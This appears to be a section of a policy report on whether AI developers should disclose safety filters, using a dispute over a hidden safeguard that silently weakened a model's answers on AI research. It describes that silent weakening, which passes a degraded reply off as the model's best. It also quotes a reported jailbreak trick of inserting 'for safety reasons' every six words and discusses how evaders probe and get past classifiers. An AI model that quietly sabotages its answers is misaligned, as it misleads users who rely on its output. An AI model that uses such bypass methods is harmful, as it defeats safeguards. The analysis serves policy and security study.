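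A fair reply is that a company may have good reasons not to help its rivals. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a newsletter review of the system card, defends Anthropic's reasons on those grounds, whatever their mix of safety and competition. A visible filter would hold back rivals just as firmly as a hidden one, but its notice would give a blocked customer evidence to take to a competitor, a journalist or a regulator.

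### Secrecy and restriction as separate complaints

Anthropic's reversal helps separate the two complaints because it ended the secrecy but kept the restriction. Lambert had already accepted the visible cybersecurity and biology filters as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and had asked why AI research didn't get the same kind of classifier. When Anthropic added one, Lambert praised the quick change but thought it did not fully restore trust.

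Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, also focused on the secrecy. He called degrading AI research without telling the user "shockingly hostile", as quoted in *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Goldman reported that Ball also thought the policy would support the view that AI safety is hype that labs use to justify monopolies. If he is right, one hidden filter could make people doubt the developer's reasons for all its visible filters, including those against biological weapons.

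Other critics would have objected even to a visible filter. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would widen the imbalance of power by using its best model for frontier research while obstructing everyone else who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, complained that people working on AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work. DeepLearning.AI's editors said outright that they objected even if Anthropic notified users. They compared the rule to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write programs that compete with its own.

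Willison disliked a model that "silently corrupts its replies" and also wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. A notice to users would address only the first complaint. Howard and the DeepLearning.AI editors are arguing about competition and access to technology, so even perfect disclosure would not resolve their complaint.

### Lessons from shadow banning

Social media companies faced a similar dispute years earlier over shadow banning, in which a platform makes a person's posts harder to find without telling them. *An end to shadow banning?* (Leerssen, 2023) defines it as a moderation sanction that the people affected can't detect. Users can see when a post disappears or their account closes, but they often can't tell when their posts have slipped down the rankings. Similarly, people using an AI system can see when a filter blocks a reply, but they often can't tell when it weakens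 one.

Leerssen argues that a regulator can define demotion as a later adjustment to the relevance score a post has earned through engagement. This answers some people's objection that demotion can't be regulated because ranking is always relative, and putting one post higher puts another lower. A weakened chatbot answer has an even clearer point of comparison, since the developer can run the same request with the filter off.

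Leerssen concedes that such a rule would miss much of a platform's power, because a platform also decides what people see through the general design of its ranking system. Training raises the same difficulty for chatbots. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that every AI company inhibits some kinds of output in ways users can't see, for instance to keep its models from writing sexual or violent material, and that the companies often don't know everything their training has inhibited. A duty to announce each filter event would cover none of this, and it might encourage developers to move restrictions from filters into training, where there is no separate event to announce. This is a real weakness in the demand for notice every time, but each filter decision is a distinct event that software can record and a developer can easily report.

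Secrecy also gives the developer an advantage in disputes about what the system did. In *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, Cotter (2023) describes what she calls black box gaslighting, in which a platform uses its authority on its own algorithms to make users doubt what they have learned about how those algorithms work. This weakens well-founded criticism. A chatbot developer could do the same to a customer who suspects a hidden filter, because only the developer holds the records.

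The Fable 5 dispute showed that secrecy can hurt an honest developer too. Many people on Twitter insisted that the hidden safeguard must affect far more than the 0.03% of traffic Anthropic had estimated. The estimate may well have been right, but critics had no way to check it.

The best-known rules for notice on social media are *The Santa Clara Principles*, which human rights groups, advocates and academics launched in 2018 and expanded after consultations in 2020 and 2021. Twelve large companies, including Apple, Google and Meta, have endorsed them. A company that follows the current version notifies every user whose content it removes or demotes, or whose account it suspends. Each notice identifies the content, cites the rule and explains how the company detected the breach. Users can appeal to a person who had no part in the original decision. The company also publishes the main criteria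 its automated systems use and how accurate those systems are, including differences between languages.

That goes well beyond what Anthropic and OpenAI tell consumers. But the Principles allow exceptions to notice, for example for spam, phishing and malware, if the company sets these out in its published policies. So even strong supporters of notice accept that a company may sometimes stay silent when dealing with attackers. The hidden Fable 5 safeguard would be hard to fit into that exception because it was aimed at a kind of engineering work rather than at attacks, but a filter against malware would come closer.

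The Principles cover only content that users create, such as posts and advertisements, so they don't directly govern a chatbot's replies. A weakened answer also does a different kind of harm than the loss of audience when a post disappears, because the user loses help and may act on bad advice.

A more general argument for disclosure doesn't depend on who wrote the content. *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Blog of the APA, 2025) applies the work of the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who holds that people subject to power have a right to an explanation. They need to understand the rules, and how the rules are applied to them, so that they can comply and avoid penalties, and so that they can hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. For an honest chemist, knowing how to comply means knowing how to phrase a question so that it gets through, which a dishonest chemist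 would also want to know.

### Withhold some filters from view

The main argument for withholding disclosure is the one Anthropic gave for its hidden safeguard. Attackers can probe a visible filter, so it has to catch more harmless requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts this reasoning but condemns the decision to hide the safeguard. It compares visible downgrades to an oracle, which an attacker can query repeatedly. The review quotes a researcher who reported getting Fable 5 to help by writing "for safety reasons" every six words and never using the word "improve". It treats such posts as mostly jokes or guesses, but an attacker could run similar experiments in earnest.

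The LessWrong post adds that many automated attacks depend on a clear signal of success or failure. If the only sign of a filter is slightly worse code, an attacking program can't easily score its attempts. One commenter predicted that a well-funded Chinese lab would still learn to recognise the weakened answers within hours. Another replied that a lab that had never seen full-strength Mythos help with AI research would have little to compare them with.

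The newsletter review even accepts that, judged only by the answers people received, the hidden filter would have been the most user-friendly option that met Anthropic's requirements. But it rejects the policy because of what people would fear.

Its argument rests on three rough figures, given here per million requests. Anthropic estimates that the hidden safeguard would weaken the answers to about 300. If a visible replacement affected ten times as many, that would be 3,000. If users worried about hidden weakening in 3% of their requests, that would be 30,000. The review judges the 3,000 visible replacements to be much the smaller harm, since those users still get an answer from Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's best public model until Fable 5 arrived. The 3% is only a supposition, but the hidden filter would be the smaller harm only if it left very few people worried.

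A developer could avoid the worry by not disclosing the filter at all, but this relies on the silence of everyone who works on it. Commenters on the LessWrong post discussed why Anthropic hadn't kept its filter secret, since the weakened answers would have been hard to detect. One suggested that secrecy would have alienated some of the company's researchers, and that if a whistleblower had revealed the filter, the damage to the company's reputation would have been ten times as great as from admitting it from the start.

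Anthropic made Fable 5's cybersecurity filter visible, although the model could have pretended to search for software flaws and reported only trivial ones. The LessWrong post raises this as a puzzle, since developers might be expected to hide the filters that matter most if hiding a filter makes it harder to beat. One good reason to make the filter visible is that honest users also ask for these searches. A hospital's security team that asked Fable 5 to check the hospital's software might take an empty report as evidence that the software was safe and leave a serious hole open. A refusal would lead the team to look for help elsewhere. Silent weakening is most dangerous where honest people rely on a negative result, as they do in security checks and toxicology.

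Secrecy may also help only briefly. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that other leading models are no more than a few months behind Fable 5 and open ones less than a year. If so, someone determined to get past a filter could soon use a different model, and hiding the filter would delay them only until then at most. Supporters of withholding can answer that a few months' delay may be useful, particularly if defenders use the time to repair software.

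### The comparison with banks

Banking law provides the best precedent for deliberate silence. In the United States, a bank that reports a suspicious transaction to the authorities may not tell anyone involved that it has done so. In the United Kingdom, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it a crime, known as tipping off, for bank staff to disclose such a report if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. A launderer who hears of a report can move the money and destroy the records.

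The rule harms some honest customers. Someone whose payment stalls while the authorities consider a report may get no explanation from the bank, and can't correct a misunderstanding they don't know about. Legislators accepted that harm. Supporters of withholding can fairly say that lawmakers in two democracies weighed a similar conflict and decided against disclosure.

However, the bank's silence protects an investigation by a public authority. The bank passes its suspicion to officials who can look into it and drop it. When a filter quietly weakens an answer, usually nobody investigates, so a mistaken suspicion may never be noticed. The bank's duty also comes from a public statute rather than its own preference, and the duty isn't aimed at the bank's competitors.

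A bank may delay or refuse a payment without giving its reason, but the law does not let it send £900 of a £1,000 transfer and issue a receipt for the full amount. The comparison therefore gives a developer good grounds for not disclosing a report to the police or a continuing inquiry into an account, and perhaps for not explaining a block. It does not justify giving a deliberately poor answer and presenting it as the model's best.

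### When a notice might hurt the user

Apart from concerns about attackers, one argument for silence is that disclosure could harm users in distress. If someone tells a chatbot that they want to die and a banner announces that a safety system has moved the conversation to another model, they may feel accused or passed along, and may stop writing when they need help. OpenAI's 2025 router handled conversations of this kind.

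Even trivial blocks can upset users. A programmer who commented on the LessWrong post had asked Fable 5 an ordinary debugging question and received a cybersecurity notice. The programmer found this jarring and "kind of offensive", and was surprised to react that way. One comment is weak evidence about people in crisis, but it makes the concern believable.

Saying nothing can hurt the same person, though. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for months may notice its tone change mid-conversation and not know why. People also find out eventually, as ChatGPT's subscribers did. OpenAI could explain the routing when a person first opens the app, and label the reply with the model's name instead of interrupting with a warning. It could also let users choose in advance how to be told about a switch. The argument from distress is a good reason to change the wording and timing of a notice, but it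 doesn't justify denying that a switch happened when the person asks.

### Disclose events and keep the details for auditors

The middle position bases disclosure on what each group can do with the information. Honest users need to know that a filter acted and roughly why, so they can rephrase the request, try another tool or complain. The exact threshold would help them very little, but an attacker could make good use of it. An auditor can check the threshold in private and tell the public whether the filter works as the developer claims. The Santa Clara Principles also encourage companies to open their systems to outside audits.

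IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, has produced the fullest official statement of what a chatbot's users should learn about its safeguards, in its *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that gave feedback on it. The guidelines are voluntary. IMDA wants every chatbot open to the public to have an "info card", a single page that works like the label on a medicine and covers four matters:

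- what the chatbot can and can't do
- how reliable and safe it is
- how the company uses and protects people's data
- how to report a problem.

IMDA asks for at least one statement on each that is specific enough for users to act on. "We take safety seriously" doesn't qualify. New users should see a short safety statement and a link to the card before they begin, and be able to reach the card from the chatbot afterwards.

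Filters belong under reliability and safety. In an annex, IMDA suggests that companies name the risks they have addressed, the safeguards against each, how they know the safeguards work and what users should do for themselves. For health, law and finance, the annex suggests disclosing whether the chatbot treats high-risk questions differently. For companion chatbots especially, it suggests explaining how the chatbot responds to people in distress. Under that suggestion, ChatGPT's safety routing would have belonged on the card from the day the routing began.

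IMDA also sets limits on disclosure. If a safety measure gives a company a competitive advantage, the company should explain what protection is in place and how effective it has been, but may keep the implementation private. It may also withhold sensitive system details and vulnerabilities that would expose the chatbot to attack. To report effectiveness, a company only needs to describe its testing, not give numerical scores. A company could therefore follow the guidelines fully without publishing how often its filters stop harmless requests.

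The rule on updates is more demanding. IMDA says a company should consider revising its card when, among other changes, a change to its filters makes the chatbot intervene "much more or much less". IMDA doesn't define "much", but both of Fable 5's big changes in the summer of 2026 would surely count: the stricter cybersecurity classifier in July and the looser biology filter in August. IMDA also recommends printing the date of the last revision on the card. A user whose familiar question had stopped working could then check for a recent change.

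Putting everything in one place would have helped with Fable 5 as well. Anthropic described the hidden safeguard on page 13 of its system card. In the launch post, which far more people were likely to read, it listed three other subjects that the classifiers covered and promised to inform users of each fallback. The promise was true for those three, but someone who read only the post would not have known that a fourth safeguard worked in secret.

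The guidelines cover only part of the middle position. IMDA doesn't ask companies to notify users when a filter acts on a particular request, and it assigns no role to auditors. It also places the main responsibility on the company that offers the chatbot, which need only disclose information reasonably available to it. If a model developer never tells a hospital about a filter, the hospital can leave the filter off its card and still follow the guidelines. IMDA does ask model developers to give relevant information to the companies that use their models, but this too is voluntary.

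People on both sides can object to the middle position. Supporters of withholding can say that it gives attackers the signal they most want, the event notice, and withholds details that attackers may be able to work out from that notice. Schneier, arguing from the other side, describes the trade-offs behind AI safety as secrets closely held by companies that expect the public to trust them, and he wants the choices and their consequences made public. A private audit replaces trust in the company with trust in the auditor, but only if the auditor is free to publish unfavorable findings.

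To serve users, auditors would also have to count the harmless requests that a filter stops. Anthropic's card reports outside testing of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters by the UK AI Security Institute and a reward scheme for people who find ways around them, but tests like these measure how hard a filter is to beat.

### Stating scope without writing a guide

The middle position depends on being able to describe what a filter covers without teaching people how to get past it. This looks fairly easy if the description only names subjects. A statement that a chatbot restricts questions about dangerous viruses would be very useful to a virologist deciding whether to pay for a subscription, but would reveal almost nothing to someone trying to make a biological weapon, who already expects the restriction. A description starts to help people evade the filter when it shows where the boundary is,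 for instance by listing the phrases that trigger the filter or giving two nearly identical requests of which only one gets through.

A list of subjects also reveals what the filter leaves out. If a developer named malware and virology but not explosives, an attacker might start with explosives. Broad headings reduce that risk, but they are less useful to honest people. Anthropic's launch post described classifiers that detect "potential misuse" related to biology and chemistry, among other subjects. Few readers would have guessed that the filter might catch the question "What is protein?"

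The missing information was how strictly the filter applied. If Anthropic had stated prominently in June that the filter blocked almost all biology queries, a biology teacher would have known to use another model, and an attacker would have learned nothing useful. A useful statement of scope should therefore include the filter's strictness as well as its subject. For example, "Most questions about virology go to a weaker model" is more useful to users than "we have safeguards for biology" and no more dangerous.

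The boundary of frontier AI development is unclear. Much safety research involves training models or examining their internals, which the LessWrong post places very close to that boundary. A developer could publish examples of requests on either side, but they would start to show everyone else where the boundary is.

Classifiers are also inconsistent. The programmer with the debugging question opened a new chat, told Fable 5 what had happened, and got the help that the filter had just blocked. No description of filtered subjects could have predicted both results.

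A developer that uses event notices can keep its description of the filter's scope fairly general, because a researcher whose question falls near the boundary can ask it and see whether a notice appears. Without notices, the researcher has only the description to rely on, so the developer faces much more pressure to make it precise. But event notices also let a patient attacker find the boundary by trial and error, even if the developer never publishes it.

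### Where the positions part

The disagreement comes down to four questions, three of them about facts and one about law:

- **Does disclosure help people evade filters?** If attackers can learn nearly as much from a missing or poor answer as from a notice, the main argument for hiding filter events loses most of its force.
- **Do notices help the people who see them?** The case for telling users every time assumes that they understand the notice and can do something about it. The argument from distress assumes that some of them would be better off without it.
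- **What does the law already require?** Where a statute demands an explanation, a developer can't choose to withhold one, and where the law protects trade secrets or security, users may not be able to insist.
- **What have appeals and transparency reports achieved on social media?** If they have led companies to correct mistakes, chatbot developers have a model to copy. If companies have mostly produced paperwork, independent auditors may matter more than notices.

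## Does disclosure help people evade filters?

How much a disclosure helps someone evade a filter depends on what it contains and on what that person could have worked out without it. The six items a developer can disclose, from a filter's existence to its detection details, differ greatly in how much they help.

### What each item gives an evader

Anyone who asks a well-known chatbot for weapons instructions already knows it has a filter. Disclosing which subjects the filter covers reveals little more, apart from any subjects it misses, and an evader could find those with a few requests.

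An event notice is more useful to someone probing a filter, because feedback from a visible block can help them. The notice adds little if the filter blocked the reply outright, since the user can already see that no answer came. If the filter sent the request to a weaker model, an observant user may notice the change anyway, as a Codex subscriber did in February 2026. The notice adds most when a filter quietly weakens an answer, since the evader might otherwise take the result for the model's best effort. These are also the cases where withholding the notice misleads honest users most.

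Evaders usually already know the reason for a block. Someone who asks for malware, for example, learns nothing from seeing the word "cybersecurity." But if the block was based on the account's history, the evader would learn from the disclosure that the wording wasn't the problem. On its June 2026 help page, OpenAI disclosed that "a high volume" of risky requests could trigger extra checks but gave no number. That was enough to explain the delay to an honest user without revealing how many attempts an evader could make before triggering the checks.

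A developer could publish the share of harmless requests that its filter blocks, since that figure is of little use to an evader. It could give auditors, rather than the public, the share of harmful requests that the filter misses, because listing those rates by subject would show where the filter is weakest.

Details about detection vary most in how much they help evaders. Cunningham and colleagues published the general design of Anthropic's weapons classifiers, but an evader who knows that design is still far from knowing which requests would pass. A copy of the classifier would help far more, because the evader could test requests in private, where the developer couldn't count the attempts, charge for them or stop them.

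### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long refused to rely on secret designs. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist and cryptographer, proposed that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon put it more bluntly: "the enemy knows the system". A key is short and easy to replace. If a spy steals it, the army can issue a new one the next day, but it can't redesign its whole cipher every time someone leaks the design.

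Developers can safely publish nearly everything about a good cipher, but not about a filter. Someone who knows how the cipher works still has to search an enormous number of possible keys, whereas a classifier has no key in this sense. It makes decisions using a huge set of numbers learned from examples, and some of those decisions are wrong. These mistakes exist whether or not the developer publishes anything, but publication makes them easier to find. Retraining the classifier removes some mistakes but may add others, and it takes much longer than changing a key.

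Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a cipher should stay secure even if attackers know everything about it except the key. A filter's closest equivalent to a key is its exact thresholds and learned parameters, so a developer should keep those private. They are harder to keep secret than a cipher's key, because every decision the filter makes reveals a little about them. The principle is still a good rule for designing filters. A developer should assume that determined attackers will learn the filter's general design and the subjects it covers, and should design the filter so that this knowledge alone doesn't defeat it.

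### When secrecy protects a system

Soldiers have usually disagreed with cryptographers and hidden their defences. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) tried to explain when each side is right. He used the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but the next one has heard the crash and walks around it.

Whether the pit is worth hiding depends on five things:

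- how well it works against a first attack
- how many times attackers can try
- how much they learn from each attempt
- whether they can tell one another
- whether the defender can move the pit between attacks.

A hidden filter may stop a first attempt, since someone who asks once and gets a weak answer may give up. Secrecy helps less after that, because anyone with an account can easily send many requests and people can immediately share what they find. Swire compared hackers to video game players, who post complete solutions online soon after a game comes out. Developers can respond by changing their filters to some extent. After the Amazon report of June 2026, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier in under three weeks.

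The last question is how much attackers learn from each attempt. Swire made an exception for surveillance because a trespasser can walk past a hidden camera repeatedly without discovering it, so the defender gains from keeping it secret. A chatbot filter that blocks a reply works like the pit, while a later review of the logs works more like the camera. Anthropic designed its hidden safeguard on frontier AI work so that attackers wouldn't notice it. But they would still have received an answer they could test, so the safeguard would have revealed more than a camera does.

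It is difficult to judge how much attackers learn, as Swire agreed in a comment on the blog of the security specialist Shostack (2004). Shostack had warned that defenders who underestimate this make bad decisions, because they assume attackers will take weeks to figure out a problem. A developer that hides its filter and then relaxes would be making this mistake.

Secrecy does have some value against attackers with little skill. Security experts told Swire that knowledge of new attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers followed a script written by someone else and were stuck if one step failed. There is also statistical evidence that publishing weaknesses helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws that researchers disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks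 spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. The closest equivalent for a filter would be a public list of harmful requests that it fails to catch. The finding is a good reason to keep such a list private, but it is much weaker evidence about event notices.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, added the other half of the calculation, which is how much disclosure helps the defenders. He named four situations:

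| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

A filter's general design belongs in the open source category, since outside researchers can point out flaws that the developer missed. Its exact thresholds belong in the military category, where details stay secret. Reports of successful bypasses belong under information sharing, because they would help both other defenders and attackers. Anthropic takes this approach to bypasses. It promised in June 2026 to pass significant ones to the US government, and it opened a programme for researchers to report new ones to it.

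### How people adapt to a rule

Most people who meet a classifier change their behaviour just to get a favourable decision, whereas Swire's attackers want to break in. Computer scientists call the study of this behaviour strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces it with the example of a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do better. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads.

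"Strategic Classification" models how people adapt to a published rule as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule, and Contestant then changes their own details if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. Jury aims to choose the rule that will be most accurate after Contestant has adapted to it.

Hardt and colleagues tested a classifier trained to expect evasion on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them labelled as spam. They simulated spammers who could easily add words to a message but would lose money by removing the link it was meant to advertise. The classifier beat a standard one even when the spammers adapted only a little. Similarly, someone trying to evade a chatbot filter can easily reword a question but still needs the dangerous substance of the answer, just as the spammer needs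 the link. A filter that judges the substance of replies should therefore suffer less from disclosure than one that reacts to phrases in the question.

Hardt and colleagues wrote that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. They allowed that some classifiers might need secrecy.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what secrecy does to a classifier's accuracy. If Jury hides the rule, people guess it, perhaps from what happened to their friends, and adapt to the guess. Call the real rule f and the guess g. Then

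price of opacity = err(f, g) − err(f, f)

where err(f, g) is the share of people whom rule f misjudges after they have adapted to g. A positive price means that secrecy has made the rule less accurate.

An invented example shows how that can happen. A bank scores 1,000 loan applicants from 0 to 99, with 100 applicants in each band of ten points. Only those with 60 or more will repay. Any applicant can add up to 10 points through tricks such as opening another credit card, which don't affect whether they repay. The bank expects this and sets its cut-off at 70. If it publishes the cut-off, everyone between 60 and 69 climbs to 70 and gets a loan. Nobody below 60 can reach 70, so the bank makes no mistakes. If the bank instead hides the cut-off and applicants believe it is 65, those between 60 and 64 climb only to 65, and those between 65 and 69 don't bother. The bank then turns away 100 people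 who would have repaid.

Now suppose the bank hadn't expected any tricks and had set the cut-off at 60. Publishing the cut-off would let in 100 bad borrowers from the band below. If the bank hid it and applicants guessed 55, none of them would reach 60.

| Cut-off | Mistakes if public | Mistakes if secret and people guess 5 points too low | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (bank expects tricks) | 0 | 100 | 0.10 |
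| 60 (bank doesn't) | 100 | 0 | −0.10 |

In this example, secrecy hurts the bank that has prepared for gaming and helps the one that hasn't. Ghalme and colleagues also found that secrecy can reduce errors, but their experiments with a classifier built to expect gaming showed that it can also add many. On artificial data, secrecy raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when each person had seen only a few past decisions, and the increase levelled off at about 30 points. They then used 20,222 records from Prosper, a lending website, and simulated how applicants would adapt. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and still by about 4 when each had seen 4,096. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits this work with first showing that a learner can make fewer errors by releasing its classifier.

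When loan applicants had little information, keeping the rule secret led to wrong refusals for roughly half of the qualified people whom an open rule would have accepted. People with few connections on the site were worse off because they had fewer decisions to learn from.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) examines rules that change over time, as filters do. It assumes that people who can't see the current rule respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and measures how long people remember old rules. If γ is 0.9, the decision-maker makes about ten times as many mistakes. Under other conditions, the multiplier is the number of different starting positions that people could disguise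 as the same one. However, the paper also assumes that a perfect rule exists and that people know the old rules exactly, neither of which is true of chatbot filters.

A filter with a wide safety margin is like the bank with its cut-off at 70. A student who doesn't know about the margin may phrase a harmless question carelessly and get blocked, so knowing how strict the filter is would help them.

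The comparison doesn't support publishing the threshold itself. The bank could rely on a threshold of 70 because nobody could add more than 10 points. Rewriting a request takes almost no effort, so a developer can't be sure that any margin is wide enough. Ghalme and colleagues also count every mistake equally, but one working set of weapons instructions could do more damage than thousands of blocked homework questions.

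### Disagreement over gaming

Legal scholars disagree about how seriously to take the threat of gaming. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, treat gaming as a normal part of life and define it as changing behaviour to alter an algorithm's estimate without changing what the algorithm is meant to measure. For example, someone who straps a fitness tracker to the dog to impress a health insurer, instead of taking up running, is gaming. Pupils who take a crash course for an entrance exam are gaming too.

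Bambauer and Zarsky include reduced transparency among the countermoves designers use against gaming. Designers can also make a model more complex, change it often, add some randomness or rely on facts that people can't easily alter. Each countermove has drawbacks, and so does gaming, which tends to favour wealthier and better-educated people. Bambauer and Zarsky don't rank these trade-offs, so their article isn't an argument for secrecy.

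In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that companies and governments exaggerate the threat of gaming. In their view, gaming is harmful only when the algorithm relies on a loose stand-in for what it is meant to judge, people can change that stand-in, and the change leads to a wrong decision. They think this combination is uncommon, largely because people can rarely tamper with the data an algorithm uses about them.

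That argument is harder to make for chatbot filters, because the user writes the text that the filter reads. The stand-in is also often loose, at least when a filter reacts to alarming words. But the last condition separates honest users from evaders. A chemist who rewords a harmless question until it passes has gamed the filter by Bambauer and Zarsky's definition, even though the filter now makes the right decision. Cofone and Strandburg would count that as a benefit of disclosure. A developer that counts all rewording as evasion will overestimate the harm its notices do.

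Cofone and Strandburg also argue that disclosure "is not an all-or-nothing matter". They cite an account of how the discussion site Reddit published its code but withheld a small part that protected its voting system from spam programs. EU law similarly exempts bulk commercial spam from its duty to explain removals. Cofone and Strandburg add that organisations have their own reasons to prefer secrecy and can choose whether to invest in a rule that is harder to game. Swire also expected companies with monopoly power to hide more than is good for society.

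Keeping rules secret doesn't stop people from trying to work around them. Ghalme and colleagues point to the abundance of online advice on improving credit scores, whose formulas are secret, and to a German project in which members of the public donated their data to reconstruct the scoring system of SCHUFA, a credit agency. The tests that lex-au ran on ChatGPT's unannounced safety router are another example. These cases show that people can learn about a system without being told about it, but not how much faster they would have learned from a notice. A developer needs to know that difference, which is probably larger for a filter that quietly weakens answers than for one that blocks them.

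### Making probing more expensive

A developer can keep its notices and still discourage evasion, for example by charging for blocked requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, explains that the company bills some requests blocked before any output "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". Anthropic charges only in subjects where false positives are rare, so honest users seldom pay for the filter's mistakes. It exempts cybersecurity, which is fairer to programmers, but this means billing doesn't discourage early probing in a subject that attracts many attackers.

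Developers can also limit evasion by tracking accounts. The account-wide checks that OpenAI described in June 2026 do this, and further risky requests could extend them. Suppose an evader needs 500 attempts to get past a filter, and a developer restricts each account after 10 flags. The evader then needs 50 accounts, and the developer has 50 chances to spot a pattern. Tracking accounts works even if the developer tells users about every block.

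A security engineer who sets off the filter all day looks much like someone probing it. OpenAI warned that reporting a mistake with the thumbs-down button would not immediately lift the account's checks. Verified access helps because it takes known professionals out of the group the developer has to watch. In the earlier example of a million requests, the filter flagged 9,990 harmless requests and 950 harmful ones. If verification removed 80% of the flags on harmless requests, 1,998 would remain, and their share of all flags would fall from 91% to about 68%. Repeated flags would then be better evidence of bad intent. The benefit depends on which people and models a programme covers. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, for instance, doesn't yet include Opus 5.5.

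Swire also suggested continually moving the pits, preferably at random. Frequently retraining a filter has a similar effect to some extent. Random decisions would confuse evaders more, but would also confuse an honest user whose question was allowed one day and blocked the next.

### A rough test

The arguments on both sides can be combined in a simple test. A developer should disclose an item if

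B × v > A × d × H

where

- B is the number of harmless requests that the filter blocks
- v is what knowing the item is worth to the person behind each of those requests
- A is the number of harmful attempts
- d is the chance that disclosure turns a failed attempt into a successful one
- H is the harm from each success, in the same units as v.

For the same million requests, B = 9,990 and A = 1,000. If an event notice has v = 1 and gives each harmful attempt an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of success (d = 0.001), it causes one extra success (1,000 × 0.001). Disclosure is then better unless that success does more than 9,990 units of harm. If a notice saves an honest user $2 worth of time, that limit is about $20,000 of harm.

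Detection details give a very different result. An exact threshold is worth little to an honest user, say v = 0.01, but might raise an evader's chance of success by 10 percentage points. The benefit is then 99.9 units and the expected harm is 100 × H, so publishing the threshold fails the test once each successful evasion does about $2 of harm. Disclosing the filter's scope passes easily in most cases, because d is close to zero and a user who learns the scope before subscribing may save much more than a few minutes.

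H should include only harm that the evader couldn't have done otherwise. Anthropic uses the same idea in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, where the first criterion is how far a bypass takes someone beyond existing tools. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion, since much weaker models could find the same software flaws.

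The answer also changes by subject. The figures below are invented, apply to an event notice and keep v at 1.

| Subject | B | A | d | Disclosure wins if H is below | In dollars, at $2 a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex scenes in fiction | 20,000 | 5,000 | 0.01 | 400 | $800 |
| Malware | 9,990 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 9,990 | About $20,000 |
| Dangerous viruses | 2,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 200,000 | $400,000 |

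For fiction, the benefits of the notice clearly outweigh the harm, because an unwanted sex scene rarely does close to $800 of damage. The comparison is less clear for malware. Most successful evasions would produce code that is easy to find elsewhere, but a few could shut down a hospital, so the average damage might be above or below $20,000.

For viruses, the limit is much higher, but the possible harm is higher still. If one success in a million led to an epidemic costing $1 trillion, the average harm per success would be $1 million, and the notice would fail the test unless d were below 0.0004. A value that low is plausible if the filter blocks the reply outright, since the evader can see the block anyway. It is less certain if the alternative to a notice is an answer weakened without telling the user.

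But v would then be more than $2, because people may act on a weakened answer. If one in 100,000 such answers led a doctor or toxicologist into a mistake costing $1 million, the 2,000 affected requests would do $20,000 of expected harm. The extra evasion would do $10,000 (10 × 0.001 × $1 million), so giving notice would be better. If one success in 10,000 caused an epidemic, rather than one in a million, the expected harm from evasion would rise to $1 million, and silence would be far better. Nobody knows these probabilities to within a factor of 100, so the test can't settle whether silence is justified for the most dangerous subjects.

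The test also assumes that the filter stays the same, whereas Anthropic argued that a visible filter has to be wider. In the newsletter review's rough figures, the visible filter affects ten times as many requests as the hidden one. At that ratio, the hidden filter does less harm only if a silently weakened answer is less than ten times as bad as a visible switch to another model, leaving aside evasion and the worry that secrecy causes. That may well be true of a request to tidy up some code, but it almost certainly isn't true of a security check.

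## What notices and refusal messages do for users

In the previous section's test, an event notice was worth $2 to each honest user, a figure chosen only for the example. The actual value of a notice depends on what the user can do after reading it. A biology student who learns that the filter also checks attached files can remove her lecture notes and ask again, while a student who sees only "I can't help with that" has to guess what to change.

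### Six replies to the same question

Suppose the student asks how a certain virus enters human cells, and a filter wrongly flags the question. The developer could send any of six replies. Their wording is invented.

| Reply | What the student sees | What the student can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." | Guess at the cause, or give up |
| Refusal naming the subject | "I can't help with this virology question." | Take virology to another tool and keep this one for other work |
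| Refusal with a reason | "I can't help, because details of this virus could be misused." | Ask for something less detailed |
| Partial answer | A general account of how viruses enter cells | Ask for the missing detail, if the student notices that it's missing |
| Fallback label | An answer with the weaker model's name on it | Use the answer, and check the harder points in a textbook |
| Weakened answer, no label | A poor answer under the usual model's name | Nothing, unless the student suspects something |

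Naming the subject improves the bare refusal with only two more words and lets the student decide where else to look. Giving a reason is more useful when the model itself has refused, because the student can respond to that reason. After a classifier block, the notice should instead suggest changing the question.

### Experiments on refusal wording

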